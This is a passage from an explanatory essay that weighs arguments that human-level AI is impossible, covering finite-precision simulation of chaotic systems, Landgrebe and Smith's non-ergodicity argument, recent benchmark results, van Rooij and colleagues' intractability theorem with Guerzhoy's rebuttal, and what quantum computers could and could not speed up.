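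According to *On the risks of using double precision in numerical simulations* (2019), Dmitri Anosov in 1967 and Rufus Bowen in 1975 showed that uniformly hyperbolic systems have the shadowing property, which means that a computed trajectory stays close to a true trajectory with a slightly different starting point. Roughly, a system is uniformly hyperbolic if small differences grow or shrink exponentially everywhere, at rates that stay above a fixed minimum. If a brain had the shadowing property, a computed simulation would be almost as good as an exact one, because it would closely match something the brain could have done.

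But shadowing doesn't guarantee that the true trajectory is typical. Boghosian and colleagues point out that a computed trajectory of the doubling map that ends at zero is a true trajectory, but an extremely rare one. Many chaotic systems are also not uniformly hyperbolic, and nobody has shown that brains are. *Revisiting Hammel et al. (1987)* (2016) found that a well-known shadowing result for the logistic map did not hold on the ordinary hardware it tested.

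Adding noise often helps, as in stochastic rounding, where the computer rounds up or down at random, with the nearer number more likely. This keeps pushing a simulation out of false cycles, and in Klöwer and colleagues' tests it made single precision about as accurate as double. Stochastic rounding also fixed a failure that Paxton and colleagues found in a soil model run in single precision, where heat stopped spreading because the computer kept rounding tiny temperature changes to zero.

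Stochastic rounding can also increase the error. With a multiplier of about 1.618, Ah-Weng and Coveney found that it reduced the final error about 165-fold in single precision but more than doubled it with 11 binary digits. At low precision, random rounding sometimes produces exactly zero, after which every multiplication also gives zero. Stochastic rounding has no effect on the doubling map, because computing that map requires no rounding.

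The doubling map needs a new random digit at the right-hand end after each step. A physical doubling circuit would get these digits from its own noise. If the noise were one part in a million, the circuit would lose all trace of its starting value after about 20 steps, and the noise would then determine its behavior. A digital computer with a source of random digits can also add one at each step, and its averages will then be correct. So the most dramatic failure in the 2019 paper depends on leaving out noise, which every real brain has.

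### An experiment that would support the argument

Klatzmann and Doerig insist that anyone who thinks continuous dynamics matter for consciousness must predict what changes when those dynamics change. The same demand applies to intelligence. Highfield's argument would gain real support from a cognitive ability that gets worse when someone digitizes a continuous model, and that stays worse at any affordable precision. A test could go like this:

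1. Build an analog circuit that does a cognitive task, such as remembering the order of several shapes by means of interacting waves.
2. Simulate the circuit digitally with the same amount of noise, using 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 bits, and shorten the time steps as well.
3. Compare how often the circuit and each simulation make mistakes in the task, ignoring whether their trajectories match.

The circuit being simulated has to be a physical device, because an ordinary computer model of a continuous system is already digital. If the simulations make no more mistakes than the circuit once they have enough bits, rounding does not matter for the ability being tested. If they still make more mistakes however many bits and time steps the researchers add, and the researchers have checked that their equations describe the circuit correctly, the result would be good evidence that the ability needs analog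 hardware.

Nobody has reported such an ability. Meanwhile, AI developers have been moving towards arithmetic with fewer digits. Ah-Weng and Coveney note that between two recent generations of its AI hardware, Nvidia cut double-precision speed by about 97 percent and raised 4-bit speed by 50 percent. AI models are not simulations of brains, though, so this trend does not replace the experiment.

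## Landgrebe and Smith's argument that minds cannot be modelled

Highfield asks how accurately a computer can solve the equations for a brain. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith think that nobody will ever have those equations. In their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025), they conclude that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. They defend this conclusion in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) against critics who appeal to the laws of physics or to AI models' rising test scores.

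They do not say that thought is uncomputable in Turing's sense or that it involves anything non-physical. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Computers run algorithms, and every algorithm implements a mathematical model.
2. To build AGI, engineers would need an adequate model of the human mind.
3. The mind is a complex system that lives among other complex systems.
4. Nobody can obtain adequate models of complex systems.
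5. So nobody can build AGI.

Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to a new situation without preparation. This is a stricter test than matching people at intellectual tasks, since people prepare for most of the tasks they do well.

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. A nuclear reactor is a logic system in normal operation but becomes complex if it runs out of control. The philosopher Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists the book's seven features of complex systems, among them that energy keeps flowing through them, their parts and boundaries change, and they are chaotic. The weather and the stock market are typical cases.

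In their book, Landgrebe and Smith define a model as adequate if its errors make no difference to the purpose it serves (quoted in Simon 2024, *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*). Whether a model of the mind is adequate therefore depends on what engineers want it for.

### Ergodicity and a losing gamble

One of the seven features, non-ergodicity, is at the centre of the 2026 paper. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at all possible cases at once:

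lim<sub>*T*→∞</sub> (1/*T*) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*T*</sup> *X*(*t*) d*t* = E[*X*]

Here *X*(*t*) is the quantity of interest at time *t*, and E[*X*] is its average over all possible cases. Dice behave this way, since the average is about 3.5 whether you roll one die a million times or a million dice once.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a fair coin flip multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6. Someone who starts with $100 has either $150 or $60 after one round, which averages $105, a gain of 5 percent. But one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, whichever comes first. The typical player therefore loses 10 percent every two rounds, or about 5 percent a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

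The two averages soon differ widely. After 100 rounds, the average over all possible outcomes is about $13,000, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents. About six players in seven have lost money. A few extremely lucky players account for the high average, so it would mislead someone deciding whether to join the game.

### From the gamble to training data

Developers train an AI model by adjusting it until its average error on known examples is small. This average is

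*R̂*(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *ℓ*(*f*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>), *y*<sub>*i*</sub>)

where *f*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) is the model's answer to example *i*, *y*<sub>*i*</sub> is the right answer and *ℓ* measures the error. Statistical theory uses this number to estimate the error on new cases, but only if the new cases come from the same probability distribution as the old ones.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that training data can never adequately sample human behaviour. People and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so the future will always contain things that the data lack. In a conversation, for instance, the speakers' intentions keep shifting and each remark changes the context for the next. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that good results on past data don't guarantee good results in the future.

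Non-ergodicity does not imply that a process cannot be modelled. Suppose someone picks at random between a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time and one that lands heads 10 percent of the time, then flips the chosen coin forever. The process is non-ergodic because the share of heads in any single run settles at 90 or 10 percent, while the average across runs is 50 percent. A simple program can usually identify the coin within a few flips and then predict the rest as well as anyone could. The gamble is just as easy to model, since a few lines of code can simulate it perfectly.

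Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is much simpler than real complex systems, which they think lack the regular patterns a model needs. Their argument therefore depends on this claim about patterns, not on ergodicity. But human behaviour has plenty of regular patterns, and they accept that language models already produce mostly correct syntax.

A program can also work on data from a new distribution without a guarantee that it will. For example, a program trained to add numbers below a thousand will also add larger numbers correctly if it has learned the rule and not just the examples.

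People face the same difficulty, because they too have experienced only the past. If limited experience made general intelligence impossible, people would not have it. Landgrebe and Smith answer that brains can cope with new situations without preparation, but an adult brain has had decades of learning, as well as whatever evolution built in. Simon also doubts that people cope with complex systems as well as the argument requires. People cannot predict next month's weather any better than computers can, so they pack for both sun and rain.

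A machine can also keep learning after its first training ends. Developers can retrain a model on recent data, and even a model with fixed weights can read the manual for a tool invented after its training. Landgrebe and Smith are confident that learning systems could not stay reliable while the world keeps changing, but they do not prove it.

### Their answer to the simulation argument

Landgrebe and Smith object that the default argument for digital AGI relies on Deutsch's principle about simulating physical systems, which is only a conjecture. Their more distinctive objection is that the principle would not help even if it were true. They accept that a brain's dynamics may be computable once known, but they deny that anyone could discover the equations and starting state of its roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles and of the surroundings with which it constantly exchanges energy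 and information.

Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody could measure all this. But these measurements would be needed only to predict what one particular brain will do, and AGI does not require that. Simon compares this to modelling realistic hurricanes without being able to predict when a given storm will reach land. An artificial mind could likewise have human-level abilities without copying any particular person's decisions.

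Simon also draws a comparison with the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine and sampler that cannot reproduce the tiny variations in a human drummer's timing. He points out that people made real music with it anyway. Someone who thinks that similar differences between brains and computers prevent intelligence has to show which ability computers lack as a result.

Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single trajectory of a non-ergodic system, and would not be a predictive model of an open environment. This is true, but a person's life is also a single trajectory. If the simulation responded to new events as the original brain would, it would be as intelligent as the original.

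### Rapaport's objection and the reply

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, finds two meanings of "cannot" in Landgrebe and Smith's book. It can mean that no currently known mathematics can model complex systems, or that no possible mathematics could. Landgrebe and Smith need the second claim, and they cite the halting problem as an example of the impossibility they mean. But Turing proved his result, and Rapaport finds that Landgrebe and Smith offer evidence only for the first claim. They say that a solution would take discoveries more far-reaching than the calculus, and they cite Werner Heisenberg and Richard Feynman, who thought no such revolution possible. Rapaport replies that the calculus would once have been just as hard to imagine.

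He also thinks an incomplete model may be good enough. People drive, talk and handle emergencies with a very partial understanding of the world, and they make mistakes in all three. Engineers built steam engines without being able to analyse them fully.

In their published reply, Landgrebe and Smith said that nobody can model, at any level of exactness, how even a parrot solves a new problem at the first attempt, so their argument does not depend on demanding a perfect model. They said that human mathematics can describe only regularities, and that this limit probably comes from the biology of our mathematical abilities.

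Landgrebe and Smith have a point about perfection, since their definition of an adequate model allows harmless errors. But the rest of their reply weakens their position. They would have to demonstrate a limit on human mathematical ability, and that limit might not apply to computers. Claude has already found mathematics that the people who built it could not.

### Benchmarks and unfamiliar work

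If the argument is sound, AI models should do badly at anything unlike their training data. High scores on standard tests seem to show otherwise, but Landgrebe and Smith consider the tests unreliable. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which the best models scored near 80 percent. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after its staff examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, presumably because the solutions were in their training data.

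Their distrust of benchmarks is partly justified. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the research group Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks, verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four. But the flaws in SWE-bench Verified included tests that rejected correct solutions, which would make scores too low.

Landgrebe and Smith also cite SWE-bench Pro, a harder test designed to keep its problems out of training data. Leading models scored about 23 percent when it first appeared, but that figure was out of date by the time Landgrebe and Smith used it. Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* gives a score of 80.3 percent for a model available in June 2026. Developers may have tuned their models to this test as well, but 23 percent was clearly not the highest score models could reach.

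Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that bad benchmarks do not prove AGI impossible. They predict that machines will fail if testers keep test material out of training and continually renew it, because machines cannot cope with sequences of text they have not seen before.

Google researchers have run something close to this test. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 new questions that are easy for people, in groups of four close variants, and kept about 80 percent of them private. Sixteen of the 18 models they tested came out after they finished collecting questions. The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the average for these five fell to 85.8 percent.

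That drop shows that the models are inconsistent, but people are too. The human volunteers got 90.8 percent of the original questions right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues did not measure the volunteers' consistency, but a person with a 90.8 percent chance of being right on each of 16 independent answers would get all 16 right only about 21 percent of the time. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the set exaggerates how often models fail at simple tasks.

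Landgrebe and Smith would expect a model to fail by giving the textbook answer to a well-known riddle even after someone has changed a key detail. Models do make this mistake, but Kelly and colleagues found that such errors, together with accepting false premises, made up only 8 percent of wrong answers. About 73 percent came from misreading images, for example by miscounting objects. Poor vision is a real gap in general ability, but counting objects such as coffee mugs is a familiar task, not an unprecedented situation.

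ARC-AGI-3 tests more directly how models handle novelty, by placing them in unfamiliar game-like environments where they have to work out what to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9 percent. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says the model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. MindStudio notes that older models took the test under less favourable conditions, and that the ARC Prize team does not regard a near-perfect score as proof of general intelligence. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that machines cannot handle situations missing from their training.

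The best evidence for Landgrebe and Smith's argument comes from ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded them by the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. None met the standard on any task. In research, the kind of open-ended work at which the argument predicts failure, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings.

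But the scores are rising quickly. In late October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. Three weeks later Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although GPT-6.2 Astra was still at 65. Progress could stall before models reach the employee standard, but there is no sign of a fixed barrier in these scores.

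In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. He defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. This definition leaves out physical work and dealing with other people. Landgrebe and Smith think machines will never acquire the practical skills behind such activities, because people exercise them unconsciously and no suitable training data could exist. Yet a robot can produce training data by recording its own attempts and errors as it practises a movement. A child also learns to ride a bicycle through practice, without being able to explain how.

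### Other substrates, and minds that nobody modelled

Landgrebe and Smith state that their argument is not about speed or hardware, and they have extended their conclusion to kinds of device that nobody has invented yet. If they are right, switching from ordinary silicon to a quantum computer or an analog chip would not help, because engineers would still lack a model of the mind to run.

The argument is much weaker against a system that nobody has to model. Natural selection produced human brains without a model, and parents have intelligent children without knowing any neuroscience. Landgrebe and Smith accept the example of children, but they say that engineers could not set up an evolutionary process because nobody has a mathematical model of how evolution works. But breeders turned wolves into dogs long before anyone had a theory of heredity.

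Simon suggests that even if no digital machine has all seven features of a complex system, neural organoids, which are lab-grown clusters of living brain cells, would. But a complex system, such as a hurricane, need not be intelligent, so organoids would offer a way around the argument only if biologists could show that such tissue can learn a wide range of skills.

Training a neural network on digital chips is already more like growing something than like writing down its equations. No one at an AI company wrote the rules of conversation that a chatbot follows. Simon adds that training itself has some features of a complex system. For example, it is non-ergodic, because the network often gets stuck in one of many possible end states.

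Landgrebe and Smith still count the trained network as a model, an implicit one with a huge number of parameters. This is a reasonable use of the word, but it means they have to prove more than that mathematicians cannot write down equations for a mind. They would have to identify something that people learn to do from limited experience and show that no artificial system could learn it from the same experience, however long it trained. The proof would also have to depend on some difference between brains and computers. The non-ergodic world cannot be that difference, because both have to deal with it.

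## Van Rooij's intractability proof and what quantum computers would change

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues present a proof of something close to a claim that Landgrebe and Smith do not prove, that artificial systems are unable to learn what people learn. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, so some program behaves as people do, but they argue that finding such a program by learning from data is intractable. If they are right, a quantum computer might seem to solve the problem, since it solves some problems much faster than any known classical method.

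### P, NP-hard and BQP

Complexity theorists classify problems by how quickly the time needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a classical computer can solve in polynomial time. One example is whether a road map has a route shorter than 100 kilometres between two given towns.

NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes far longer. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. One NP-hard problem is deciding whether a salesman can visit every town on a map and return home within 1,000 kilometres. Twenty towns allow about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> different tours. Good programs avoid checking most of them, but no known method is fast on every map.

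BQP contains the yes-or-no problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with at most a one-in-three chance of error. Repeated runs can make that chance as small as needed. One example is deciding whether a given whole number has a factor between 1 and a given limit. BQP includes all of P. Most researchers believe that P and NP are different and that no NP-hard problem is in BQP, but neither claim has been proved.

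### What the learner has to do

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to build a human-like AI under ideal conditions, a task they call AI-by-Learning. The engineer can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, and the data contain no errors.

In the formal version, a situation *s* is a string of *n* bits and a behaviour is a string of *m* bits. *B* is the set of all behaviours, and *B*<sub>*s*</sub> is the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation *s*. The engineer gets a whole number *K* and a way to draw pairs of situations and behaviours from a probability distribution *D*. The engineer has to output a program, at most *K* bits long, for an algorithm *A* that satisfies

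Pr<sub>*s*∼*D*<sub>*n*</sub></sub>[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*<sub>*s*</sub>] ≥ |*B*<sub>*s*</sub>|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

The fraction |*B*<sub>*s*</sub>|/|*B*| is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random, so the program has to beat chance by at least *ε*(*n*). The engineer has to produce such a program only with probability *δ*(*n*). Both *ε* and *δ* can be very small, as long as they are at least 1/*n*<sup>*d*</sup> for some fixed *d* once *n* is large enough. For example, with *d* = 3 and situations of 1,000 bits, only one attempt in a billion would have to succeed, and the resulting program would have to beat chance by only a billionth.

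### The reduction

The proof relies on an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone can draw examples that pair a string *x* of *n* bits with a single bit *y*, and knows that one of two things is true:

- Perfect: an efficient program of at most *k* bits gives the right *y* every time.
- Chance: no program of at most *k* bits is right with probability above 1/2 + 1/2<sup>*r*</sup>, where *r* = *n*<sup>1−*c*</sup> and *c* is a constant between 0 and 1.

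Perfect-vs-Chance is the problem of determining which of the two cases holds. A theorem by Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, implies that this problem is NP-hard. His translation from other NP problems uses random numbers, so a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance would give a fast randomized method for every problem in NP.

Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

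1. Suppose that some method solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each *x* as a situation and each *y* as a behaviour, and set *K* = *k*.
3. Run the learning method many times, test each program it produces on fresh examples, and keep the best one.
4. If that program clearly does better than chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

In the chance case, no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip, so the tests will not find one. In the perfect case, a good program exists, and enough runs of the learning method will almost certainly find one. The learning method would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists, a result they call the Ingenia Theorem.

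The theorem depends on the widely held but unproved belief that some NP problems have no fast randomized methods. It concerns the difficulty of finding a human-like program, so it leaves open whether such a program would run quickly.

### The conclusion about human-like AI

Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one whole capacity such as language. They call existing systems "decoys" and argue that these systems behave wrongly in exponentially many situations, and seem human-like only because people don't test them hard enough.

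They also think that building a mind piece by piece would not help. If engineers could quickly model each capacity and quickly join the models, they would have a fast way to build the whole, which the theorem is supposed to rule out.

Van Rooij and colleagues are partly arguing against the claim that AGI is inevitable. They say that anyone who claims a search is bound to succeed in practice needs a method that finds what it is looking for in a realistic time. This is reasonable, and nobody has a proof that AGI must arrive. But their conclusion that current methods cannot produce AGI is a much stronger claim.

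### Guerzhoy's objection

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy noticed that the proof uses no facts about people. His paper *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers use to train image classifiers. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that learning to label these photographs is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do it well in 2012. The same reasoning would also show that it is intractable to learn whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, an even simpler task that is certainly tractable.

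He traces the mistake to a change in the meaning of *D*. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, *D* is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample in polynomial time, and their appendix requires the learning method to work "regardless of the distribution". A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case the second step of the argument does not hold.

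If the method must work for every such distribution, the proof succeeds but shows only that no efficient method can learn every pattern an efficient program could produce. Guerzhoy notes that this has been familiar since Leslie Valiant's 1984 work on learning theory.

Van Rooij has stressed that the distribution is not completely arbitrary, since a computer must be able to sample from it efficiently. Guerzhoy answers that this condition rules out very little. For example, a computer can efficiently produce strings of gibberish that no person would write. He thinks a proof that human behaviour is "almost" arbitrary would be very interesting, but van Rooij and colleagues do not give one. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), van Rooij and Guest still treat the 2024 result as established.

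Another problem is that the theorem's standard of success is trivial to meet for real human behaviour, though Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing AI systems fail to meet even this low standard. Suppose that behaviours are typed replies of ten characters, or 80 bits, so there are about 10<sup>24</sup> of them. If a billion of those would be natural replies in a given situation, a random string is natural about once in 10<sup>15</sup> tries. A program that always prints "Not sure" would be natural in perhaps one situation in a hundred, which beats random picking by almost a full percentage point. That is far more than the theorem requires, and writing the program takes no machine learning. The hard cases come from distributions that look nothing like real human behaviour.

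### Why worst-case hardness proves little

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P and NP differ, no method solves an NP-hard problem quickly on every input, but this does not identify which inputs are slow. Guerzhoy's example is satisfiability, the NP-hard problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. It becomes easy if the formula is a list of conditions with only two parts each, such as "A or B". Setting A to false forces B to be true, which may force other values, and a program can follow these forced choices quickly even with a million variables. It would be a mistake to call a particular formula hard because satisfiability is NP-hard, and Guerzhoy thinks van Rooij and colleagues make the same mistake about human behaviour.

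Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, sentences follow grammar and chess players make legal moves. A learning method can exploit this structure through its inductive bias, its built-in preference for some patterns over others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet applied the same feature detectors across the whole image, because an object such as a dog can appear anywhere in it. Guerzhoy acknowledges that nobody can be sure of finding the right bias for AGI, but he knows of no proof that one cannot be found.

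A defender of the theorem might say that people with pencil and paper can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour includes patterns of every kind. Guerzhoy replies that this makes the problem easier if the data include the written working. Without it, the task may become impossible for uninteresting reasons. For instance, no program or other person can learn to predict messages that someone encrypts with a secret random key as long as the message.

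The limit on program size also matters, because in the chance case of Perfect-vs-Chance, only programs up to a certain length are useless, and a longer one might work well. Hirahara places his result between proper learning, in which the answer must have the same form as the hidden rule, and improper learning, in which any efficient program will do. AI developers routinely build larger models when smaller ones fail. Some cryptographic patterns are thought to be unlearnable even by much larger programs, but cryptographers designed them to be unlearnable.

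NP-hardness also doesn't determine the size at which a problem becomes impractical. Van Rooij and colleagues expect situations of real-world complexity to require astronomical computing resources, but their theorem is about how requirements grow as *n* increases without limit. It gives no figure for when *n* is the number of bits in a conversation or a day's work.

A stronger argument would show that learning is hard on typical inputs. Nobody has proved that NP problems would be hard on average if P and NP differ. Hirahara and Nanashima connect this question to learning in *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, which shows that NP is hard on average if and only if it is hard on average to estimate the length of the shortest program that fits data about as well as possible. Average-case hardness would still apply to some efficiently produced distribution, and someone would have to show that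 human behaviour resembles that distribution.

Experience with other NP-hard problems is also a reason for caution. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) argues that AI and other advances have already brought most of the practical benefits people hoped to get from a proof that P equals NP. *Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that arguments based on how computing time grows often ignore extra resources and the large returns a small advantage in intelligence can bring.

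Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, classifies the theorem as an argument about learnability, because it assumes that a suitable program exists and runs fast. He finds that many other doubts about language models also reduce to doubts about learnability. He also argues from evolution that if ordinary physical processes produced people, and producing such organisms is intractable, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth.

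He has overlooked an easier explanation, which follows from his own earlier objection, that producing people may not be one of the hard cases. Evolution also did not have to solve AI-by-Learning, since it had no human behaviour to copy. Some AI training does not have to solve it either. A program can improve at mathematics by practising and having a computer check its proofs, without imitating anyone, and AGI need not behave like a person.

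### Searching with a quantum computer

If the theorem did apply to human behaviour, a quantum computer probably would not get around it. The same reduction would let a quantum learning method that outputs ordinary programs solve Perfect-vs-Chance in polynomial time. A quantum computer could then solve every problem in NP efficiently, which most researchers do not believe is possible.

A quantum computer's bits can be in a superposition of every possible answer, but measuring the superposition gives only one of them, at random. To be useful, a quantum algorithm has to make the wrong answers cancel and the right ones reinforce each other before anyone measures. The popular description of a quantum computer as trying all the answers at once leaves out this step.

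Lov Grover found a general way to do this in 1996. Each possibility in a superposition has an amplitude, a number whose squared size is the probability of finding that possibility. To search *N* possibilities for the one that passes a test:

1. Start with equal amplitudes for all *N*.
2. Flip the sign of the amplitude of the possibility that passes. The machine does this by running the test on the superposition, so nobody has to know the answer beforehand.
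3. Replace each amplitude *a* with twice the average amplitude minus *a*.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about (π/4)√*N* times, then measure.

With four possibilities, each amplitude starts at 1/2. Step 2 changes the right answer's amplitude to −1/2, so the average is 1/4. Step 3 then changes each wrong answer's amplitude to 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 and the right answer's to 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so one round finds the answer with certainty.

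For a search among 2<sup>100</sup> possibilities, Grover's method needs about 2<sup>50</sup> rounds. At a billion trials a second, 2<sup>100</sup> trials would take about 40 trillion years, while 2<sup>50</sup> would take 13 days. A quantum computer would run far fewer rounds per second, because each test involves many operations and the machine has to correct errors throughout. At 10,000 rounds a second, the search would take about 3,600 years. Splitting the search among machines helps less than with ordinary computers, since a million quantum computers would finish only about a thousand times sooner.

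The number of rounds still grows exponentially. A problem with 200 bits takes about 2<sup>100</sup> rounds, as many as made the 100-bit search hopeless for an ordinary computer. In 1997 Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better than Grover's if all it can do is test possibilities. An algorithm for an NP-hard problem could also exploit the problem's structure, but nobody has found structure that would make such an algorithm efficient.

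### Problems with larger gains

Peter Shor's 1994 method for factoring whole numbers gains much more, because factoring has a hidden repeating pattern. For example, 15 can be factored using the powers of 7. When divided by 15, they leave remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat, so the period is 4. Half the period is 2, and 7² = 49. The numbers on either side of 49, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5 with 15, respectively.

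For a number with hundreds of digits, the period is far too long to find by listing remainders. A quantum computer prepares a superposition of many powers together with their remainders, then applies an operation that makes the amplitudes cancel except at values related to the period. The running time grows only polynomially with the number of digits. No published classical method runs in polynomial time, though nobody has proved that none can.

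The other large gain is in simulating quantum systems such as molecules and unusual materials. An exact description of 50 quantum bits generally takes 2<sup>50</sup> amplitudes, or about a million billion numbers, and each additional bit doubles the total. A quantum computer can represent such a system directly. Still, chemists often get good results from classical approximations, because many molecules can be described well with far fewer numbers.

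All these gains are in speed. As Deutsch's result implies, none of them makes an uncomputable function computable.

### Getting data in and answers out

Machine learning looks like a natural use for quantum computers because it consists largely of operations on long lists of numbers, and a few quantum bits can encode a very long list in their amplitudes. Forty quantum bits have about a trillion amplitudes. In 2009 Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published a quantum method for solving *N* linear equations. Under certain conditions, its running time grows with the number of digits in *N* rather than with *N* itself. Many proposals for quantum machine learning build on this method.

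The first obstacle is loading the data. If a training set has a trillion unrelated numbers, a machine that reads them one by one takes a trillion steps before the fast part of the calculation begins. A quantum memory could let the computer look up many entries in superposition, but engineers would still have to fill it and protect it from errors. Loading is easy mainly when a short formula generates the data.

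Reading the result is just as difficult. The solution to the trillion equations is stored in the amplitudes of 40 quantum bits, but a measurement yields only 40 ordinary bits and destroys the superposition. Recovering all trillion numbers, for example to use them as the weights of a trained AI model, would require repeating the calculation at least billions of times. The method is useful when only a summary of the solution is needed, such as an average.

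Some of the expected speed-ups have also turned out to depend on how the data are stored. In 2018 Ewin Tang showed that a classical algorithm for recommending products to customers could be only polynomially slower than a quantum algorithm that had seemed exponentially faster than any classical one. The classical algorithm needs similarly convenient access to the data.

Quantum machines have a clearer advantage when the data are themselves quantum. In 2022 Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues reported tests with up to 40 quantum bits. A learner that could store quantum states and process them jointly needed far fewer experiments to learn certain properties than one that measured each state separately. This could matter for physics and chemistry. The advantage does not apply to text, photographs or recordings of speech, which are classical data.

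### Error-corrected hardware

Factoring large numbers with Shor's algorithm takes billions of operations, and present quantum bits make an error roughly once in a thousand operations. Engineers therefore spread the information in one reliable "logical" quantum bit over many physical ones and repeatedly check for errors without measuring the stored information. This works only if the physical error rate is below a threshold, because above it the extra quantum bits and checks introduce more errors than they fix.

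In December 2024 Google's quantum group published results from a superconducting chip that operated below the threshold. The largest version of its code used 101 physical quantum bits to store one logical bit and could correct any three errors at a time. Its logical error rate was 0.143 percent per error-checking cycle, and each step up in code size cut the rate by a factor of about 2.14. The logical bit lasted more than twice as long as the chip's best physical bit.

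If that factor held for larger codes, a logical bit made of about 1,500 physical ones would have an error rate below one in a million per cycle. A cycle takes about 1.1 microseconds, so an error would still occur roughly every second and a half. Long calculations would therefore need larger codes or better physical bits. The Google experiment also stored information without calculating with it, and calculating with many logical bits is harder.

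Other groups have used different hardware. In late 2025, a Harvard-led team described a machine with up to 448 neutral atoms that combined the main elements of error-corrected computing, including repeated correction and operations on logical bits. The company Quantinuum reported a machine with 98 trapped ions in which operations on two quantum bits failed about eight times in 10,000.

Craig Gidney of Google estimated in 2025 that a machine with just under a million physical quantum bits could factor a 2,048-bit number, a common size in cryptography, in less than a week. His 2019 estimate with Martin Ekerå was 20 million, so better algorithms have greatly reduced the size of the machine needed. A million is still about 2,000 times as many as the Harvard machine has. A million physical quantum bits would also yield at most a few thousand logical ones, while a large AI model has billions of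 weights.

### What would make a quantum computer necessary

AGI would need a quantum computer if there were a task that people can do, that no classical method can do in a practical amount of time, and that a quantum computer can do efficiently. No known task meets all three conditions.

Factoring meets the last condition and probably the second, but people are very bad at it. In October 2025 Google reported that a quantum chip had measured an interference effect in about two hours, and estimated that a leading supercomputer would need about three years. People cannot do that task at all without the chip. In 2021 Yunchao Liu, Srinivasan Arunachalam and Kristan Temme built a classification problem that a quantum learner can solve efficiently and a classical one cannot, provided that a problem closely related to factoring is hard for classical computers. To a person, the examples would look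 like random numbers with random labels.

Planning a salesman's tour is closer to everyday life. People who see a few dozen towns on a map can quickly draw a tour only slightly longer than the shortest one. But simple classical programs find tours at least as good, and finding the shortest tour is NP-hard, so quantum computers are not expected to do it efficiently either. Conversation, vision and mathematical proof fail the second condition, because ordinary computers already do much of all three.

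Chemistry is the most plausible case for general intelligence needing quantum hardware, because a general intelligence should be able to do a chemist's job and some molecules may be beyond any classical simulation. But human chemists can't simulate those molecules in their heads either. They run experiments, and could rent time on a quantum computer. A digital AGI could do both while running on classical hardware itself.

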